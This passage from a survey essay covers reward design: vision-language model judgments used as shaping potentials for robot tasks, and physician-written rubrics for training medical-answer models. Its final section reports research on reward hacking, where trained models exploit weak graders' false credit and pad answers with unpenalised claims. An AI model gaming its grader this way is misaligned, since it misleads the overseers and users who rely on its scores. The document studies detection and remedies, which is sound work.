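Suppose the network scores a closed drawer −2, a half-open one 0 and an open one 2. The potentials are then 0.11, 0.45 and 0.79. With γ = 0.99, opening the drawer halfway earns 0.99 × 0.45 − 0.11, or about 0.34, and closing it again loses about the same amount. The factor of 0.9 keeps every potential below the task's own reward of 1, so a step that reaches the goal and ends the run still has a positive total reward.

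The 1999 theorem holds for any potential, so wrong answers from the model cannot change which policies are best. Suppose the model misclassifies a gripper in front of a handle as an open drawer, giving a score of 0.8. If that score were the reward, the agent could stand still and collect 0.8 at every step. If the score is used as a potential instead, the agent is rewarded only once, for arriving. Each further step there adds 0.99 × 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.008, so the agent gains nothing by staying.

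A bad potential can still delay learning. The potential also changes as new answers come in, and each time the software recalculates the shaping rewards for all stored experience. Müller and Kudenko acknowledge that these changes may make it harder for the agent's estimates to settle.

The person supplies only a short goal, such as "Press a button". But the agent also needs the task's own reward, which the simulator gives at every step where the object is in its goal position. The model therefore replaces only the shaping, and code must still detect success. On a real robot, a person or another detector would have to do this.

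The researchers also adjusted the model's images and prompts. In one simulator, they removed coloured markers from the images. In the other, they told the model where to find an oddly placed light switch and which of two top burners to turn on. In their longer prompt for that simulator, they told it to judge the object's state first and the gripper's distance from the object second. This ranking is a specialist's definition of progress, though they used the same prompt for every task in that simulator.

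### Seven robot tasks

Müller and Kudenko tested the method on four tasks in Meta-World, where a simulated arm works at a table, and three in Franka Kitchen, where the arm works among many distracting objects. They compared four rewards:

- the task's own sparse reward
- a hand-written dense reward that used the positions of the gripper and the object
- the sparse reward plus the output of RL-VLM-F
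- the sparse reward plus shaping from the learned potential

They trained five agents for each combination and measured how much of the sparse reward each agent collected. To check the model's answers separately, they took 100 images from expert runs of each task and asked the model about every pair in both orders. Always choosing the first image would have been right 49.5% of the time.

| Task | Correct answers | Effect of the learned potential |
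|---|---|---|
| Press a button | 59.4% | Faster than both the sparse and the hand-written reward |
| Open a window | 54.7% | Faster than the sparse reward |
| Open a drawer | 47.7% | Slightly better than the sparse reward |
| Open a door | 48.5% | Slightly better than the sparse reward |
| Open a microwave | 75.3% | Faster than the sparse reward |
| Turn on a burner | 70.2% | Faster than the sparse reward |
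| Switch on a light | 60.4% | Faster than the sparse reward |

The RL-VLM-F reward helped about as much as the potential on the window and microwave tasks, but it interfered with learning on the button, burner and light tasks. This is the best evidence for using the judgments as a potential, because both methods used the same kind of comparison.

The accuracy figures are low partly because the model is biased toward the second image. In Meta-World, it preferred that image in at least 80% of comparisons, and in 94% of those for the window. The bias does limited damage because the software draws pairs in random order. Contradictory answers about similar pairs push the scores closer together, but the few correct preferences can still put the scores in the right order.

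The kitchen answers were more accurate, but Müller and Kudenko used a different model and a longer prompt there, so the cause is unclear. Despite the better answers, learning in the kitchen was slower and less reliable, probably because the robot has more joints to control. The accuracy test used images from experts, while during training the model has to judge images from an agent that is still learning.

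The researchers also replaced the model on the door task with code that gave a chosen percentage of correct answers. More accurate answers led to faster learning, with clear gains at 60% and above. Agents given only wrong answers did worse at first than those with the sparse reward but eventually did better. The researchers suggest that even a misleading potential made the agents explore more. Some of the small gains on the drawer and door tasks may therefore have had nothing to do with whether the model's answers were correct.

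The method needs little compute. The models had 8 and 16 billion parameters and fit on a single graphics processor, and 10 comparisons per batch worked about as well as 40. The potential looks like a safe addition for tasks where success is easy to detect, though the hand-written dense reward is still faster on most tasks.

### One reward model for many robots

Müller and Kudenko's network learns one task at a time. Other researchers train a reward model on many robot tasks and then use it on new ones.

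Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, started with about five demonstrations of each of 15 to 20 tasks, plus a large public collection of robot videos. They trained a model to rate a successful video as 10% complete after a tenth of its frames, 20% after two tenths, and so on, and to rate a video that does not match the instruction as 0% complete throughout.

Successful demonstrations contain no failures, so the researchers made some by playing parts of the videos backwards. If a robot reaches for a cup and grasps it, reversing the last few frames makes it look as if the robot dropped the cup. In a ten-frame video that plays forward to frame six and then reverses, the progress targets rise to 0.6 and then fall to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. This teaches the model to lower its progress estimate when the robot moves further from completing the task.

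A user can then describe a new task in a sentence, and the robot practises with the model's estimates as its reward. Zhang and colleagues report that this beat other methods by a factor of two in simulation and improved a real two-armed robot's earlier policies by a factor of five. The simulated tasks were new but related to the training tasks, such as closing a door after training on opening one. A person had to signal when the robot had succeeded, because a fixed progress threshold did not work across new tasks.

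In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained a model to grade a whole attempt from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect). To get examples of failure, they kept a successful video and changed the instruction. For instance, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became an example of failing to clean the pot. They also cut videos off before the robot had finished.

A human annotator checked each of the 2,831 test examples, whose task descriptions did not appear in the training data. The larger RoboReward model was off by 0.67 points on average, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5 mini and 0.91 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained for robotics. RoboReward's error varied widely, and on a two-armed robot it was 1.39 points.

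Robometer estimates progress and success in each frame of a video. Liang and Korkmaz's team trained it on over a million videos from 21 types of robot. During training it also learns to pick the better of two attempts, so it can use failed attempts without anyone deciding how far each one got. In scenes absent from its training data, it ranked failed, partial and successful attempts with a Kendall's tau of 0.64, compared with 0.50 for the better-scoring RoboReward model. Ignoring ties, Robometer ordered about 82% of pairs correctly, and RoboReward about 75%.

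Both teams used their models to train real robot arms that already had a basic policy. The table shows success rates over 20 trials.

| Task | Before training | RoboReward | Other reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a toy monkey onto a towel | 5% | 50% | Human: 75%; Gemini: 10% |
| Open a drawer | 10% | 80% | Human: 90%; Gemini: 45% |
| Robometer's one-stage task | 20% | 55% | Robometer: 85% |
| Robometer's two-stage task | 20% | 20% | Robometer: 70% |

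These are large improvements on real robots, and Robometer's one-stage result took at most 45 minutes of practice. On the monkey task, though, the robot succeeded 10 times with RoboReward and 15 times with a human grader, in 20 trials each, and that gap could be luck. The lower two rows come from Robometer's own developers, who used the smaller RoboReward model. People still had to put the objects back between attempts.

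### Rewards for work that only looks finished

A person can easily spot some of the errors. Lee and colleagues found that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that had missed the handle and left the drawer closed, and to another that was still holding the monkey above the towel. It gave 2 out of 5 to a robot that had opened the drawer. When asked to describe the failed drawer attempt, the model described the gripper grasping the handle and pulling. The video didn't clearly show either action, and the model had apparently filled in what usually happens next.

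In Robometer's tests, RoboReward often gave the maximum score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and taught the robot to repeat the mistake.

As with game instructions, rewarding failures usually does more harm than missing successes. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) showed this by randomly changing a simulated agent's rewards. An agent early in training fails most of the time, so even a low false-positive rate rewards many failures. Suppose a robot succeeds in 10 of 1,000 attempts, and a model recognises 9 of the successes but also passes 10% of the failures. Of the 108 attempts it rewards, 99 are failures. A stricter model that misses half the successes and passes no failures gives only 5 rewards, all for successes.

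A model can also misjudge the order of events. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* simulated a reward that credited later instructions before the agent had completed earlier ones, and this trapped the agent in a cycle of useless actions.

Most robot reward models also don't use potential-based shaping, which would keep the added reward from changing the optimal policy. ReWiND, for example, adds estimated progress directly to the reward at every step, so a robot could collect more reward by pausing just short of the goal if success ends the run.

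Standard tests can miss such faults. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* that any score that rises with time will agree with the order of frames in a successful video. In Robometer's experiments, a version trained only to estimate progress had a correlation of 0.93 with frame order in new scenes, but a Kendall's tau of 0.31 when ranking good and bad attempts. Adding comparisons and failed attempts to the training raised the tau to 0.64 and left the correlation almost unchanged.

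The survey therefore tested 27 models on 1,117 real-robot videos labeled with what was true at each moment. Some videos showed motion without effect, the wrong destination, or a result that the robot later undid. The best models' final scores were good enough to choose between whole attempts, but their step-by-step scores followed the time elapsed more closely than the state of the task. When the video did not show the decisive detail, no model indicated that it lacked the evidence to judge.

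### What pretraining replaces

The StarCraft II narration system needed a hand-written rule and a set of labelled game states for each command. A pretrained model already connects words such as "drawer" and "open" with pictures, so a new goal needs neither a rule nor a new dataset. The Robometer team also trained a smaller network, based on ReWiND's, on the same million videos but without a pretrained vision-language model at its core. Its tau in new scenes was 0.01, though some of the difference from Robometer may come from its smaller size.

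General pretraining includes too few examples of robots failing. Liang and colleagues trained an ordinary vision-language model on 11,000 robot attempts, including failures, and it still ranked attempts with a tau of only about 0.1. Robometer reached 0.44 without that extra training and 0.80 with it. RoboReward's smaller model had an average error of 1.45 points when trained without artificial failures and 0.85 when trained with them. Specialists no longer write a detector for each subgoal, but they still have to collect or construct failures to train the model.

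A hand-written detector can also use information that an image may not show. Code in a simulator can read a drawer's exact position, while a vision-language model has to estimate it from pixels. Robometer cannot measure contact forces or tell whether a grip is secure until the result becomes visible, and it may miss rare kinds of failure. For tasks that depend on such details, a sensor and a few lines of code may still work better.

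None of the studies of these four systems reports testing a goal written by a lay trainer. The goal sentences are simple, but a user who typed "turn on the top burner" might not realise that the kitchen had two top burners. The user could discover the ambiguity by seeing how the model judged a few pairs of images, and could then add the word "left" without any knowledge of reinforcement learning.

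## Specialist-written rubrics in the training of language models

Anyone can see whether a robot has opened a drawer, but a language model's answer can be much harder to judge. In mathematics and programming, software can compare the final answer with the correct one or run tests on the code, and developers use the result as a reward. Medical and legal advice has no such check, and a lay reader may not recognise a wrong answer.

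*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a question from the training data about how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer is only about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast can cause complications. A careful lay rater who checked the arithmetic would probably approve an answer of 780.

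Doctors and ordinary users also prefer different answers. For *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three physicians judge each of 7,034 pairs of answers to medical questions. Users had already picked the better answer in each pair. The physicians were unanimous on 55.2% of the pairs and split two to one on the rest, so any two of them agreed about 70% of the time. They agreed with the users 60% to 64% of the time. The difference is modest, but it suggests users miss some of what physicians look for.

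Some developers have therefore gone back to having experts design the reward. These experts know medicine or law and need to know very little about reinforcement learning.

### From criteria to a reward

A *rubric* is a list of weighted criteria for scoring an answer. An expert writes one for a particular question. A second language model, the *grader*, reads an answer and marks each criterion as met or not met. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the reward by adding the weights of the good criteria the answer meets and the bad ones it avoids. They then divide by the total of all the weights, ignoring minus signs.

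Suppose someone asks how to treat a small burn from a hot pan, and the rubric has four criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to cool the burn under running water for about 20 minutes | 5 | Met | Met |
| Says when to see a doctor | 3 | Met | Met |
| Says to cover the burn with a clean dressing | 2 | Not met | Met |
| Recommends putting butter on the burn | −5 | Not met | Met |

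Answer A earns (5 + 3 + 5)/15 = 0.87. Answer B includes all the good advice but also recommends butter, so it earns (5 + 3 + 2)/15 = 0.67. A model that refused to answer would earn 5/15 = 0.33 because it didn't mention butter.

Rewarding a refusal does no harm here. The usual training algorithm, GRPO, has the model write several answers to the same question and makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. In effect, it learns from each answer's advantage, as COACH does. Adding the same amount to every score therefore does not change what the model learns, and the refusal still ranks last of the three.

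The model also gets one reward for a whole answer. The expert therefore doesn't have to consider discounting or loops of reward, which led many of the practitioners who designed rewards for Hungry Thirsty to make mistakes. However, the rubric is the entire reward, with no separate measure of success.

### The physicians behind HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) shows how much expert work rubrics can require. OpenAI published it to evaluate how well models answer health questions, though other researchers have since trained models on its criteria. A model gains points for good behaviour listed in the criteria and loses points for bad behaviour. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria, which cover 5,000 conversations with a median of 11 criteria each.

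The grader is GPT-4.1. To check its marks, OpenAI had physicians mark model responses against 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the resulting 60,896 judgments. Two physicians typically marked each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of them.

The physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so a grader that always answered "met" would be right 77% of the time. HealthBench therefore uses *macro-F1*, which scores the grader separately on "met" and "not met" and averages the two. A perfect grader would score 1, and one that always answered "met" about 0.44. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, agreeing with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the test on 3,000 cases and got 0.707.

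Borgohain and Mariathas found that the choice of physician explained only 2.4% of the variation in marks, so more consistent physicians would not help much. The choice of criterion explained 15.8%, and the rest depended on the particular case. Physicians were more likely to disagree when a conversation left out information that someone could have supplied, but not when the medical question itself was uncertain. Supplying that information might reduce disagreement, although its absence explained only about 3% of the variation.

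*ClinConsensus* also describes the cost of building a similar test for Chinese medicine, with 2,500 cases and 30 criteria for each. Physicians spent roughly 8 to 16 hours writing each case, nearly 30,000 hours in all, before other physicians reviewed the work. Building the test cost about 1.6 million yuan. Grading is cheap by comparison. *Autorubric* (2026) reports spending about $12 on the grader for a small training run that used expert-curated criteria.

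### Training on rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that sells training data, studied whether rubrics could be used to train models, not only to test them. They collected about 20,000 medical questions with reference answers and had GPT-4o write a rubric for each, with 7.5 criteria on average. A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini graded them.

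They then tested the trained model on HealthBench, using the physicians' criteria. It scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a model whose grader had simply rated each answer from 1 to 10. A similar experiment with science questions raised scores on a multiple-choice test by up to 7%. Using the same general criteria for every question, such as "the response is concise", worked less well than writing a rubric for each one.

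The best version showed the grader the whole rubric and asked for a single score from 1 to 10, instead of using the weighted share. The researchers found that fixed weights could be brittle and hard to tune, though such weights make it easier to see why an answer received its score.

In another experiment, Gunjal and colleagues compared physicians' rubrics with machine-written ones. They trained models on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested them on 1,000 others.

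| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Rating from 1 to 10, using a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Machine-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Machine-written rubric, using a reference answer | 35.9% |

Physicians' rubrics outperformed machine-written ones by 2.8 percentage points when the machine had no reference answer. When it had a reference answer, its rubrics did as well as the physicians' or slightly better, though a 1.1-point difference could easily be due to chance.

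The reference answers brought expert knowledge into those rubrics. A model trained to imitate expert answers scored only 20.4%, so such answers seem more useful as a source of criteria than as examples to copy. Experts who find it easier to write a good answer than to list what makes it good could still contribute to the reward.

### What machine-written criteria miss

The gap is much wider on questions chosen to be difficult. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of answers on general subjects such as coding, science and everyday chat. In many pairs, the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. Human annotators wrote a rubric for each question without seeing the answers. Seven language models then picked the better answer in each pair, using either their own rubrics or the human ones.

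| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Human-written rubrics raised accuracy by 22 to 28 percentage points across all seven judges, compared with rubrics the judges wrote themselves. Generating more rubrics did not close the gap. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell slightly, from 48.0% to 46.8%, when it used 32 rubrics instead of four.

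A machine-written rubric can give the worse answer a higher score. In one example, a user asks, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric requires the answer to point this out and ask for the rate. The machine-written rubric checks the arithmetic, so it gives a higher score to an answer that assumes a rate of 3% than to one that asks.

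Zhang and colleagues compared the criteria from five rubric-writing methods with the human ones. The methods recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and more than half of each method's criteria matched no human criterion. *RubricRAG* (2026) found a similar weakness on HealthBench, where machine-written rubrics captured some of the general intent of the physicians' criteria but missed their clinical detail.

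The 2.8-point gap in training is probably smaller because most training questions are less misleading than RubricBench's, and a rubric that fails on hard pairs can still rank many ordinary answers correctly. RubricBench also measures how well models judge answers, so it doesn't show how much worse a model would perform if it were trained on those judgments.

### Rubrics from choices and corrections

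Lyu and colleagues reduced the experts' work by asking them to choose between answers and correct drafted rubrics instead of writing rubrics from scratch. After the physicians had voted on a pair of answers, GPT-5.1 received the question, both answers and the majority's choice, and drafted between 7 and 20 criteria. One physician pointed out errors and omissions, GPT-5.1 revised the draft, and a second physician checked the result. If the two physicians disagreed, the rubric went through another round. About three quarters of the rubrics needed only one round.

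The work took 111 physicians 632 hours and cost $15,173, or about five and a half minutes and $2.16 per rubric. If the total covers the three votes, the review and the final check, each step took about a minute on average, so the physicians may have missed subtle errors.

Training with the rubrics still raised a small model's score on the harder part of HealthBench from 5.2% to 22.9%. The researchers then worked with physicians to condense the rubrics into 119 general principles, such as giving ordered next steps when a problem might be urgent. GPT-5.1 used the principles to write rubrics for 16,872 new questions without a physician checking each one.

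In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) similarly reused HealthBench's criteria. They grouped those written for tasks involving health data into 29 general criteria, and a language model selected the relevant ones for each question. They report that models trained this way performed about as well as models trained on the physicians' original rubrics. They also say that the method still needs expert work but spreads its cost over more questions.

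A rubric can also come from examples of expert work. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes a system that writes rubrics for scientific papers. At first, a grader using its rubrics scored a model's writing an average of 4.2 points higher than the experts'. Another model then repeatedly revised the instructions for writing the rubrics, until the grader scored the experts' writing 2.76 points higher on papers not used in the revision. The experts contributed only their papers. However, the final rubrics had the unwanted effect of rewarding the model being graded for turning every section into a miniature paper.

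### Learning from the comments themselves

In ClinAlign, software turned the physicians' comments into criteria, which a grader then used to produce a score. Other researchers try to train a model directly on written comments because comments, unlike scores, can explain what is wrong with an answer.

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces how these methods developed. In early work from 2023, a model revised its answer in response to a comment, and researchers then trained it only on the revised answer. Later methods kept the comment in the training data so that the model could learn how comments lead to corrections.

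*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) trains a model to write answers that fit a given comment, much as an image generator learns to draw pictures that fit a caption. The model learns first from stored comments and then from comments on its new answers. Nobody has to choose weights or decide how many points a comment is worth.

These methods could suit experts who would rather comment on an answer than fill in a form, but a model writes a huge number of answers during training, and people are slow to comment on them. *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026) notes that in earlier work people typically supplied the comments before training. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026) uses a language model as the teacher instead. The teacher comments only when the student's answer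 fails an automatic check, so the method relies on a kind of check that medical advice lacks.

### Answers that please the grader

A model trained on a rubric may exploit mistakes by the grader or gaps in the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues, also at Scale AI, tested for both problems using medical and science questions with machine-written rubrics.

To find the grader's mistakes, the researchers trained one model with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, checked the results against the same rubrics. At each checkpoint, the researchers measured the share of newly credited criteria for which all three checkers rejected the credit.

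This share rose from 39% to 65% during training on medical questions with the weak grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one. Typical mistakes were giving full credit to an answer that met only half of a criterion, or crediting a claim that the answer never made. *MetaRubric* (2026) calls a similar fault *vacuous credit*.

The weak grader's scores kept rising even after the answers had stopped improving, so they could not show when to end the training. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a test that does not require a better grader. The model writes answers with access to the rubric, and the test measures how much less likely the same model would be to write them without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the model learns what the rubrics require. When it stops shrinking, further training is probably just teaching the model to exploit the grader's errors.

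A better grader cannot fix a gap in the rubric. The three checkers compared the medical model trained with the stronger grader with the original model. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without them. They rated the trained model's answers as more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

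The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 8.6% depended on avoiding errors or other faults. In the burn example, a model could give all three pieces of good advice and add ten false claims without losing a point, as long as none of the false claims involved butter. The evidence is not conclusive, because the checkers are language models with biases and the researchers trained only one model in each condition.

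Researchers have begun to test remedies. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) give a grader known biases so they can see when a model starts to exploit them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out some criteria at random during training, which makes it harder for a model to tailor its answers to a fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faulty rubrics before training begins.

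Better negative criteria would also help, and physicians seem to write more negative criteria than language models do. In HealthBench, 22.5% of the weight is for avoiding faults, compared with 8.6% in the machine-written rubrics. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the negative criteria from their machine-written rubrics, the trained model's score did not change. They suspect that language models are poor at predicting which mistakes matter.

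Physicians need only medical knowledge to say what a good answer should contain, but they also need to know something about the model to predict how it will pad its answers to get a higher score. The people training the model could provide this knowledge by showing physicians the answers it writes as its scores rise, and asking them to add criteria for the faults they find.
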